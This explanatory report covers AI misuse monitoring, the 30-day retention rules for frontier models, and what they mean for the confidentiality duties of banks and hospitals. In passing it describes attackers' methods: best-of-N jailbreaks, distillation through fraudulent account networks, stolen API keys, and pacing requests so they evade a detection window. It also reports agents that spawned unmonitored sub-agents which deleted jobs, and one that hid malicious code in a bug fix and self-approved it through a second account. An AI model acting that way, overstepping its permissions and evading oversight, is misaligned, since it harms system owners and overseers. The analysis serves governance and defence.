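# AI misuse monitoring and the confidentiality duties of banks, hospitals and public bodies

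## What do AI developers inspect, and why does that trouble regulated customers?

Misuse monitoring means that a developer inspects how customers use its AI models. The developer checks prompts (what customers send to a model), outputs (what the model returns) and account activity for prohibited or dangerous use, such as cyberattacks, fraud, work on biological weapons or the use of stolen accounts. It also looks for agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that exceed their instructions.

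Banks, hospitals and public agencies send account records, patient notes and unpublished decisions to the same models. Sector rules limit who may see that material, for what purpose, and for how long. *Regulated customer* here means any organisation under such rules.

Some regulated customers had relied on zero data retention (ZDR), a developer's commitment not to store prompts and outputs once the model has answered. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that since 9 June 2026, prompts and outputs from the most capable Claude models must by default be stored for 30 days, so that software can look for misuse across many requests. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, the first generally available model under the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Anthropic has since worked with more than 100 customers on an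 alternative.

### What monitoring consists of

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how this monitoring works. Safety classifiers, which are themselves AI models, flag possible violations in prompts and outputs during the conversation. Several can run at once, each watching for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system may add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or account closure.

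A slower analysis follows, in which software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. Investigators compare an account's activity with typical usage, look for sudden spikes, and check what they find against outside reports of attacks. People review some of the results.

Developers therefore inspect more than the words of a prompt. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, keeps abuse monitoring logs that may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results. For a regulated customer, the derived data can be as sensitive as the original. For example, a one-line summary of a named company's questions about refinancing its debts reveals most of what the bank was supposed to keep confidential.

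### One request, from a bank to a model and back

Suppose a lending officer at a bank asks a Claude Fable model to summarise a corporate client's accounts and draft a credit memo. The bank uses the model through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers.

The officer types a sentence, and the bank's application adds the client's statements, and perhaps records from an internal database, before sending the request outside the bank. The bank may first scan and log all of this itself, as large firms have long done to catch dishonest insiders.

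According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock compares the bank's storage setting with what the model requires when a request arrives. If the model requires storage and the bank has chosen none, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error. A bank without a special exemption can use the Fable models only under a setting that lets AWS store the content and have AWS staff review it.

The request then reaches the model, which runs inside AWS. Anthropic cannot access the account that hosts it, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Classifiers scan the traffic at this stage. Services may also make short-lived copies for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's own service, for example, can hold an encrypted working form of a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same text twice.

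The officer gets the memo within seconds, but AWS keeps the prompt and output for up to 30 days. If the bank has allowed Bedrock to process requests in other regions, the copy is stored in the region that processed the request. Software analyses the stored traffic offline, and AWS employees may read some of it. AWS's documentation is unclear about how much they may read. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits potential human review of Fable 5 traffic to content that a classifier has flagged, while *Data retention* allows AWS to review any request to that model.

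Customer content may also leave the cloud platform and reach the model's developer. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, the only permitted setting sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days with human review. For every earlier model on the platform, the data had stayed within AWS. The research firm Securosis complained that a neutral broker had become a "passthrough". AWS now states that it shares no content with model developers, and it keeps the old setting only as a legacy option that no longer causes sharing. A bank that assessed the risks of using Fable 5 on Bedrock in June would therefore have described a different data flow from the one AWS describes now.

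Who handles a customer's data depends on the service. Anthropic also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which is easily mistaken for Bedrock, but there Anthropic itself handles the stored data. Microsoft monitors the use of models it sells directly in its Foundry service, including OpenAI's, and says that the content is not available to the models' developers. The lending officer would notice no difference between these services, but the bank's compliance department has to know which one the application calls.

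### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Along that route five different things can happen to the client's information. Vendors' promises usually concern one or two of them.

| Act | What happens | Does it need a stored copy? | Does a person read the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning in real time | Software labels a prompt or output as it passes | No | No |
| Storing | A system writes the content to lasting storage | Yes | Not necessarily |
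| Human review | An employee of the developer or cloud provider reads it | In practice, yes | Yes |
| Use for training | The developer uses the content to improve a model | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Disclosure to others | The holder passes it to another company, an authority or a court | Usually | The recipient may |

AI developers' assurances about training tend to be their firmest and narrowest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each state that they do not train models on business customers' content without permission, but all three may store some of it to look for misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes, for law firms, hospitals and banks, between a promise not to train on a customer's records and a promise not to keep a copy of them. A hospital that has obtained only the first promise still has to account for any copy on someone else's servers.

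A provider that promises not to store prompts may still scan them. Some customers may temporarily use the Fable models under zero data retention (ZDR), but Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all their traffic. Microsoft also runs automated reviews, some of them by language models, without storing the prompts. ZDR also has exceptions. If OpenAI's scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, the company keeps the image for a person to examine, whatever the customer's retention setting.

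The name of Bedrock's `store` option can mislead programmers, because setting it to false affects only the copy kept for the customer's convenience. AWS warns that data sent to some models may still be kept for safety review, in a place from which the customer cannot retrieve it.

A developer can also store content without having its staff read it. In one of its arrangements, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. This protects the content from curious employees, but the company's software can still access it, since the software must decrypt text to analyse it.

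Disclosure is the hardest of the five to rule out by promise, because the company holding the data does not always decide whether to disclose it. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never held their data. AWS may report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, or to another authority, a disclosure to which few customers would object.

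### Why the customer stays answerable

The lending client gave its accounts to the bank, but it did not choose the AI developer, has no contract with it and could not supervise it. If the bank's duty ended when it passed the information to a supplier, any institution could shed its obligations by hiring one. Lawmakers and supervisors have prevented this through several bodies of law, each of which uses different terms.

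Bank supervisors use the term outsourcing when a bank pays an outside firm to do something it would otherwise do itself. In the United States, outsourcing is one form of "third-party relationship", and the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* says that using a third party "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility to operate soundly and obey the law. Such a relationship can exist without a contract or payment, so the guidance may cover a developer that a bank reaches only through a cloud platform. US agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026, under which banks would remain liable for their suppliers' actions in regulated activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

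*General provisions*, the opening chapter of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines a controller as the party that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and a processor as a party that handles the data on the controller's behalf. A bank that decides to run client files through a model is normally a controller. Its supplier is a processor while it acts for the bank, but lawyers disagree about whether a developer that monitors for its own reasons is still acting for the bank. "Processing" in the GDPR includes consulting and using data as well as storing them, so a scan counts as processing even if it stores nothing.

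HIPAA, the US health privacy law, defines a "business associate" as a supplier that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on behalf of a health provider or insurer. McDonald Hopkins' *Who is a HIPAA business associate?* explains that this includes cloud vendors. The provider must obtain written assurances from the supplier before sharing patient information, and may be liable for a supplier that acts as its agent.

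Beneath the different vocabularies, a compliance officer has to answer much the same three questions about any supplier.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers said their own staff need to review flagged conversations, because rules tightly govern access to information such as privileged legal material and drug-safety reports. A developer's reviewer may therefore be unsuitable, however trustworthy.

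A US health provider may give patient information to a business associate only to help carry out the provider's own functions. As the law firm FBT Gibbons restates the rule, the business associate may not use the information independently, except as needed for its own proper management and administration. It is unclear whether hunting for hackers fits that exception.

How long developers keep the data also matters. The US health department's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* call for all patient information to be returned or destroyed when the contract ends, if feasible. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. A 30-day monitoring log is an extra copy of the data, kept until a date the hospital did not choose.

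Real-time scanning is the awkward case because it still raises the question of why the content is being processed, even though no person sees it and nothing is kept afterwards.

### Where the two sides collide

Anthropic argues that a system which analyses each interaction alone and then discards it will miss sophisticated misuse spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts. The developer therefore wants to compare records across customers and over time, but the customer may share only what its own purpose needs. For the credit memo, the model must process the client's accounts for a few seconds. Once the officer has the answer, the bank doesn't need anyone outside to hold a record of it.

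A developer monitoring for misuse cannot tell in advance which records will matter. A request may look innocent until software compares it with two hundred others, so the developer has to keep the innocent requests too. At a bank, nearly all requests are innocent and many are confidential, so the developer keeps confidential records even though it has no particular interest in the client's accounts.

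The two purposes are also hard to separate. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials of business customers. If a thief is using the lending officer's account, monitoring that catches the thief directly serves the bank. But if the same records help expose an espionage campaign against someone else, the benefit goes to others, and the bank will find it harder to argue that its client's information had to be in those records.

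An arrangement that works for both AI developers and regulated customers would have to pass three tests. First, it must still detect misuse, including misuse that shows only across many requests. Zero data retention with only real-time scanning fails this test if developers are right about how attackers work.

A monitoring system must also keep protected content from unauthorised people, including the developer's staff, the cloud provider's staff, an intruder who breaks into the log, and anyone who receives an alert that includes too much of that content. Who counts as authorised depends on the sector, so the same design could be acceptable for a manufacturer but unlawful for a hospital.

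Someone accountable has to act on alerts. Sending alerts to the customer keeps the content inside the institution, but it helps only if a specific person there has the duty to investigate and the power to shut down an account, and it helps least when that person is the one misusing the model.

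## Why do developers say that checking one request at a time is not enough?

A safety classifier that discards each prompt after labelling it cannot compare that prompt with later ones. Developers therefore want cross-session detection, which looks for misuse across many requests, sessions or accounts and requires some record of earlier activity.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists the patterns it is concerned about: repeated probing of safeguards, coordinated accounts, threats disguised as routine research, and agents that keep acting after being told to stop. It gives no examples. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, mainly from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat intelligence report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what attackers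 can do but not how often they do it.

### Harm built from ordinary requests

A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such activity is hard to catch because each request seems "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls, and a classifier checking only those briefings could have flagged it.

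A fraud case supports the argument better. A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps where Claude posed as many of the supposed singles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that the users were paying to talk to software.

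The espionage operation that Anthropic labels GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations, in fields including healthcare, finance and government. Anthropic describes only three cases in which the group got in or took data: an education-technology company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency. The Chinese-speaking operators had a lead agent divide the work among many other agents running in parallel. They saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions so that each session could resume the campaign. A classifier checking one agent's request would have covered only a fragment of the operation.

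Attackers also test the safeguards. In what Anthropic calls best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker submits hundreds of near-identical prompts, hoping the model will answer one. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier prompts might block 299 of them and miss the next, with no way to tell that it was the three-hundredth attempt. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's internal reasoning, and then used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign.

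That lab was engaged in illicit distillation, which means training a model on another company's model outputs without permission. Distillation campaigns provide the clearest evidence of coordinated accounts. One campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Inspecting one account could not show that it was connected to thousands of others.

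### Stolen keys and agents that go too far

An API key is a secret string of characters that lets a customer's software use a model. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys during break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist switched between several keys so that the requests blended in with the key owners' normal traffic.

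Anthropic's August 2026 risk report adds a claim that matters more to a bank because it concerns attacks on the customer itself. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data and staff. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, though the exact number is not given.

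Agents can also do damage that nobody intended. The same risk report describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others that ran without permission checks or outside monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

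In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ten of 122 runs of one challenge led to unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent offered a software project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to make the change look approved. Opening an account, fixing a bug and approving a change are all routine for programmers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's model was running without cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave.

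Keeping records does not guarantee that anyone will examine them. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and three incidents involved break-ins at real websites. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) objects that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review of its records.

### How weak signals add up

A short calculation shows why developers want to combine requests. Suppose one account in a million is malicious, and a malicious account is three times as likely as an innocent one to produce any given suspicious request. For a sense of scale, one Anthropic analysis draws on 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse over a year.

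Each suspicious request multiplies the odds of malice by three. One such request raises them from one in a million to three in a million, which is too low for any sensible reviewer to act on. Ten independent signals multiply the starting odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which gives a probability of about 6%. Fifteen multiply them by 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, which gives about 93%. A classifier that is nearly useless on one request can therefore provide strong evidence over fifteen, if the monitoring system keeps track of them.

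"Independent" here means that, among innocent accounts or among malicious ones, one suspicious request does not make another more likely. Real requests are not independent in this sense. A bank's security tester asks about software flaws all day, so fifteen suspicious requests may reflect a single fact about that person's job. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a tester, and testers trigger the classifier as often as attackers do. Testers then outnumber attackers a thousand to one, and further suspicious requests do not help tell the two groups apart. After fifteen such requests, the probability that the account is malicious is about 0.1% instead of 93%.

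The calculation also leaves out the requests that raised no suspicion. If innocent accounts trigger the classifier on 1% of requests and malicious ones on 3%, then in a thousand requests an innocent account would trigger it about ten times and a malicious one about thirty. An account that triggers it fifteen times in a thousand requests looks more like an innocent one. The developer therefore needs at least a count of the requests that raised no suspicion, though not necessarily their text.

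### Ten true cases and ten thousand false ones

A second problem arises when misuse is rare. Suppose ten million requests contain ten cases of misuse, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent requests. That produces about 10,000 false alerts, so even if the classifier catches all ten cases, only about one alert in a thousand is real. If people review every flagged conversation, they read thousands of innocent customers' records to find those ten cases.

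Classifiers in use today can flag more than that. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 passes sensitive queries to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions. This is a precaution, not an accusation, so the figure does not measure false alarms, but a reviewer could not read anything close to that share of a bank's traffic. Enforcement also produces errors. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed 52,000 appeals with Anthropic, and the company overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed. That figure excludes users who never appealed.

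The usual remedy is a second, more careful check before a person reviews the alerts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic uses a second stage on its own internal traffic to filter out false positives, and about 50 agent sessions a week go on to human reviewers. In the example above, a second test with the same 0.1% error rate would cut 10,000 false alerts to about ten, if its errors were independent of the first test's.

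Comparing requests across sessions can serve as that second test. It could therefore reduce the number of confidential conversations that people read, though it increases the number stored. A hospital might accept that exchange if it worries mainly about strangers reading patient notes, but would not if it worries mainly about copies on other companies' servers.

### Everything, flagged items or only signals?

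The evidence supports keeping some memory of past requests. Whether that memory must contain every prompt and output depends on the threat.

Detecting coordinated accounts requires the least access to what users write. Anthropic says it identifies the networks behind distillation partly through metadata (data about the traffic, not its content) and signs of irregular activity. Repeated probing would show up in a count of blocked requests, or in numerical fingerprints that show when prompts are nearly identical. These signals reveal less than the full text, unless they include written summaries.

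Storing only flagged items works when one request is alarming enough to start an investigation. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. But storing only flagged items would miss the dating apps, whose individual exchanges raised no flag, and would leave investigators few records from the weeks before the first alert.

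Checking one request at a time also fails when the classifier fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this gap the most serious matter in the risk report. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of flags, so Anthropic could check for harm only because it had kept transcripts. It ran a newer model over them and found no evidence of concerning misuse. If it had stored only flagged conversations, it would have had no transcripts or risk scores to check, because nothing had been flagged or scored.

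Full storage therefore lets developers search old traffic for a pattern they have only just learned to recognise. This helps most against slow, well-disguised campaigns such as the procurement scheme, and only a little against bulk abuse, which developers could detect from less detailed records.

Except for one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Claude Fable or the related Mythos models, which weakens the case for imposing full storage on the most capable models in particular. The Chinese lab Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up when the safeguards degraded its results, and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. This is some evidence that real-time checks work. Anthropic can reply that Fable was on sale for less than three months of the period the report covers, and that a successful attack with a stronger model would do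 more damage.

The need for stored content does not mean that the developer has to store it. OpenAI accepts the argument for comparing requests over time, but proposes leaving the content of zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers on infrastructure those customers control.

### Why 30 days?

Anthropic says that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time", but this does not explain why the period is 30 days. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had completed an internal study of how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. The 30-day rule took effect two months later.

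Keeping records for 30 days suits the published cases reasonably well. Seven days of records would have covered a third of the three-week run on the stolen key and about a quarter of the hacktivist's campaign. One researcher spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. But the ShinyHunters affiliates needed about three hours to turn a stolen token into full control of a victim's cloud systems. Analysing records quickly matters far more against an attack that fast than keeping them for a long time.

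A detector also does not need to see a whole campaign, only enough of it. The worked example shows how much depends on the attacker's pace:

| Suspicious requests | 7-day log | 30-day log | 90-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 14 signals, 83% | 60 signals, near certainty | 180 signals, near certainty |
| One every two days | 3 signals, 0.003% | 15 signals, 93% | 45 signals, near certainty |
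| One every six days | 1 signal, 0.0003% | 5 signals, 0.02% | 15 signals, 93% |

The percentages depend on the unrealistic assumption of independence, but the general point still holds. Whatever the limit, a patient attacker who knows it can slow down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not disclosed how long a window its newer, customer-held system will analyse, and that the length determines what an attacker could hide by spacing out activity. Keeping the length secret may help detection, but it prevents customers from judging whether the storage is proportionate.

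The longer a developer stores requests, the more of them a break-in could expose. For a bank that sends 10,000 requests a day, a seven-day log holds 70,000, a 30-day log 300,000 and a 90-day log 900,000. The argument from rare failures also sets no clear limit on storage time, since a 30-day log would have covered only the last month of the eleven-month classifier gap. The public evidence makes 30 days more defensible than seven, but it does not show that 30 is better than 20 or 45. A developer could also keep full text for a week and only the scores for three months, which would catch many slow attackers while storing much less confidential material.

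### Are banks and hospitals a safe exception?

There appears to be no public figure for the share of known misuse cases that involved regulated customers. Anthropic has not said how many cases involved stolen business credentials, or which industries the credentials came from. The healthcare and finance organisations in the GTG-10007 case were targets of the attack, which does not mean that anyone misused their Claude accounts.

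The case for an exception starts with the developer knowing who the customer is. Many of the September cases relied on false names, disguised locations or unauthorised resellers, and a developer that signs a contract with a known hospital avoids most of that. In the worked example, if vetting made malicious accounts a hundred times rarer, a detector would need about four more signals to reach the same confidence, which is a substantial reason to treat an alert from such a customer with more caution.

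But vetting establishes only who opened the account. Someone who steals the account's key can hide behind the customer's trusted name, and Anthropic lists this cover among the things attackers gain from stolen credentials. ZDR can make their activity even harder to see. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a ZDR service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through ZDR partners after Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Those partners were intermediaries, not hospitals, so the case shows that attackers value unrecorded access but doesn't show that they have obtained it from a regulated institution.

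How much text a bank must store to protect itself depends on what it uses the model for. If a key serves only a credit memo application, nobody should be using it to ask how to break into a website, and the bank could block such questions without storing any client files. No such simple rule works for a general assistant that thousands of employees use for programming and research, where a thief's requests could look much like theirs. The argument for comparing requests over time is strongest in that case.

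## What do developers' terms now let them keep and read?

An outside company may store more or less of a bank's traffic depending on which model the bank uses and which company sells it access. The table compares the defaults that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud publish with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and its terms for Covered Models. Anthropic uses that label for models capable enough to carry extra retention rules.

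| Service and model | What the company keeps by default | For how long | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | Logs of all use, which may include prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Approval from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's own service, older Claude models | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Approval from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's own service, Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Temporary ZDR or customer-held storage |
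| Microsoft Foundry, models Microsoft sells directly | Samples, when software detects signs of abuse | Not stated | Approval from Microsoft |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Temporary ZDR |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's GPT models | Flagged traffic only | Up to 30 days | ZDR on request |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | A Google Cloud Master Agreement |
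| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and the main GPT models | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Approval from the model's developer |

OpenAI's GPT models are subject to different data retention rules depending on who sells them. Google logs everything customers send to the models, while AWS keeps only what a classifier has flagged. Since the models are equally dangerous on both services, either Google stores more than detection needs or AWS stores too little, unless the two companies' customers differ a great deal.

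Microsoft has also changed what it stores. In 2024 it stored every prompt and output for up to 30 days, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*. By May 2026, software reviewed the traffic first without storing it, and Microsoft kept samples only for human reviewers. Microsoft reduced its storage as models became more capable, just before Anthropic decided to increase its own.

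What a developer may keep and read can depend as much on the type of contract as on the model. Google logs flagged Gemini prompts but exempts customers with a Master Agreement, which replaces its standard online terms. A large bank probably has such an agreement, but a small clinic probably doesn't. Microsoft's exemption usually goes to customers with a managed enterprise account, according to an answer on the Microsoft Q&A forum. Approval from one seller doesn't carry over to another, so a hospital that has zero data retention from OpenAI must apply again, through Google, to get it for the same models on Google Cloud.

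### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI offers two exemptions from its default abuse log. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the log but leaves every feature working, including those that store conversations for the customer's convenience. Zero Data Retention also turns off optional storage in the main text services. A hospital that chooses Modified Abuse Monitoring could keep its patients' details out of the abuse log but still leave them on OpenAI's servers for a month, because one of the main services stores responses by default.

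Some features must store data to work, so zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover them. OpenAI lists uploaded files, saved conversations, hosted agents and batch jobs (large sets of requests that run in the background) among these features, and keeps much of that material until the customer deletes it. If a bank with a ZDR account submits a thousand loan files as an overnight batch, ZDR does not cover those files.

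Anthropic offers zero data retention (ZDR) only for its API and for products that use an organisation's own API key, such as the coding tool Claude Code. Unless the contract says otherwise, ZDR does not cover Claude for Work, the chat product that an ordinary bank employee would probably use. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Google stores queries for up to three days when a model uses Google Search, and stores prompts and outputs for 30 days when a model uses Google Maps. Customers can prevent this storage only by not using those features. A programmer who adds a Google Maps lookup to a hospital's application can therefore cause Google to store prompts and outputs without anyone changing a contract.

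ZDR can also affect how a customer organises its accounts. Apart from the temporary exemption, Anthropic does not offer it in any workspace where staff can access a Covered Model, so a bank that wants Fable for some work and ZDR for the rest has to separate the two. On Microsoft's cloud, this requires a separate subscription. On Bedrock, however, AWS keeps nothing from the older Claude Opus 4.8, even in a project that also uses Fable.

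Google uses the term "zero data retention" (ZDR) most loosely, applying it to what may be a good arrangement but one that still allows data to be stored. Google Cloud may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its model for security work. Google considers this consistent with ZDR for customers with a Master Agreement, because the logs stay inside the customer's environment and Google has no right to have people read them.

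Several kinds of record survive even where ZDR applies in full:

- **Classifier results.** Anthropic keeps these to enforce its usage policy. They contain no prompt, but a high score for biological risk on a drug company's account could still hint at what the company is working on.
- **Content connected with misuse.** Anthropic's ZDR agreements allow it to store prompts and outputs where it needs them to combat misuse. The exception has no fixed time limit.
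- **Suspected child sexual abuse images.** OpenAI's exception for these exists because US law requires it to report apparent cases. A hospital that submits clinical photographs of children has a particular reason to ask what happens after a false match.
- **Material under a legal hold.** The order in the *New York Times* case did not affect ZDR content, but a similar one could reach uploaded files, classifier results and anything else on this list.

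### OpenAI can take ZDR away

OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers. It promises advance written notice but does not say how much. If a model becomes ineligible, one of two other arrangements applies.

Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. The customer's existing terms still apply to other traffic. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity.

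Under Private Retention (formerly Eyes Off), the arrangement mentioned earlier, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs that its staff do not normally read. OpenAI attaches no condition about severe risk. The general terms do not limit how much content OpenAI may keep, though its description of one service mentions flagged content and a sample of requests.

A bank worried about outsiders reading inside information would probably prefer Private Retention. A hospital that has to account for every copy of a patient's record might prefer Safety Retention, since most of its traffic would leave no copy. But OpenAI makes the choice, and a switch to either could force a customer to redo the risk assessment it did when it bought the service. This makes OpenAI's ZDR a weaker commitment than its name suggests, although OpenAI can withdraw it only for specific customers, whereas Anthropic's rule initially covered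 everyone.

### The 30-day rule, from June to November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June with a data retention rule that applied on every cloud platform. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. It changed nothing for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Anthropic said that Fable and Mythos share an underlying model and that Fable has extra safeguards. It called the retention rule a conservative measure for models this capable.

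InfoQ reported that the data-sharing setting Fable 5 required on Bedrock went live at the same minute as the models, without notice to customers' security teams. European users faced new contract terms and a revised list of suppliers handling their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, warned that US authorities could demand data that Anthropic held. A German user called the requirement a "deal breaker", and another pointed out that their health-data contract covered AWS but not Anthropic.

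On 12 June, soon after these first objections, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off both models for all users, citing a US export control directive unrelated to data retention. The objections resumed when access returned. Microsoft, which sells Claude through its own cloud, was among the companies that objected, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

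An adviser to companies adopting AI told Forlini (2026), in *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, of an "almost allergic reaction" among customers. The adviser spoke anonymously because their company works closely with Anthropic, so the remark is unlikely to have been a rival's sales pitch. In July Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies that pay for AI also have to reveal their knowledge. His concern is mainly that AI developers will learn their customers' business, which is a different complaint from the one about misuse logs. But customers who doubt the developers' promise not to train on their data have more to fear from a stored copy, which helps explain why the two complaints merged.

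In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its data-logging rule would be unpopular and would put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. About a week later, OpenAI declined to follow, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted that passage.

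On 19 August OpenAI said it would continue to offer ZDR for its most capable models, although it too wanted to compare requests over time. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI's solution was Private Safety Processing, in which software compares related requests and reports the kind of risk it finds to OpenAI without showing staff the text.

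Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect. It lets customers keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control. Anthropic said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 under zero data retention (ZDR) until the alternative was ready.

AWS changed its contract the next day, deleting a sentence about transferring customer content to Anthropic for abuse detection, according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. This was one of 13 material changes to the contract that ConductAtlas recorded in 115 days. A bank that reviews its suppliers' terms once a year would miss most of them.

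Some published terms still conflict. Google Cloud tells customers they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic states that data retained through Google's platform stays there. Google also promises to keep logs for this class of model in the region the customer selected, but elsewhere says it keeps GPT logs in the United States by default. Before sending any data, a European bank would need written answers on whether Anthropic would receive it and where Google would keep the logs.

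Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the Covered Models list on 9 November. By 23 November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in public beta by then, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), published two days later.

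The temporary ZDR covers only a customer's own internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock, AWS will end it on 31 December 2026 and return to the standard 30-day storage. AWS plans to let customers supply their own storage and encryption keys. A bank that waited for the beta therefore had less than six weeks to approve and install a new monitoring system, at a time of year when many banks restrict changes to their computer systems.

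### Who may read what Anthropic and others keep

By default, no Anthropic employee can read conversations stored under the 30-day rule. Staff gain access only through what Anthropic calls a controlled path, for instance when its automated systems flag something as potentially harmful. Anthropic does not say that a flag is the only grounds for access. A small group of approved reviewers reads the conversations, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Eligible customers can also get their own access records and use encryption keys that they control.

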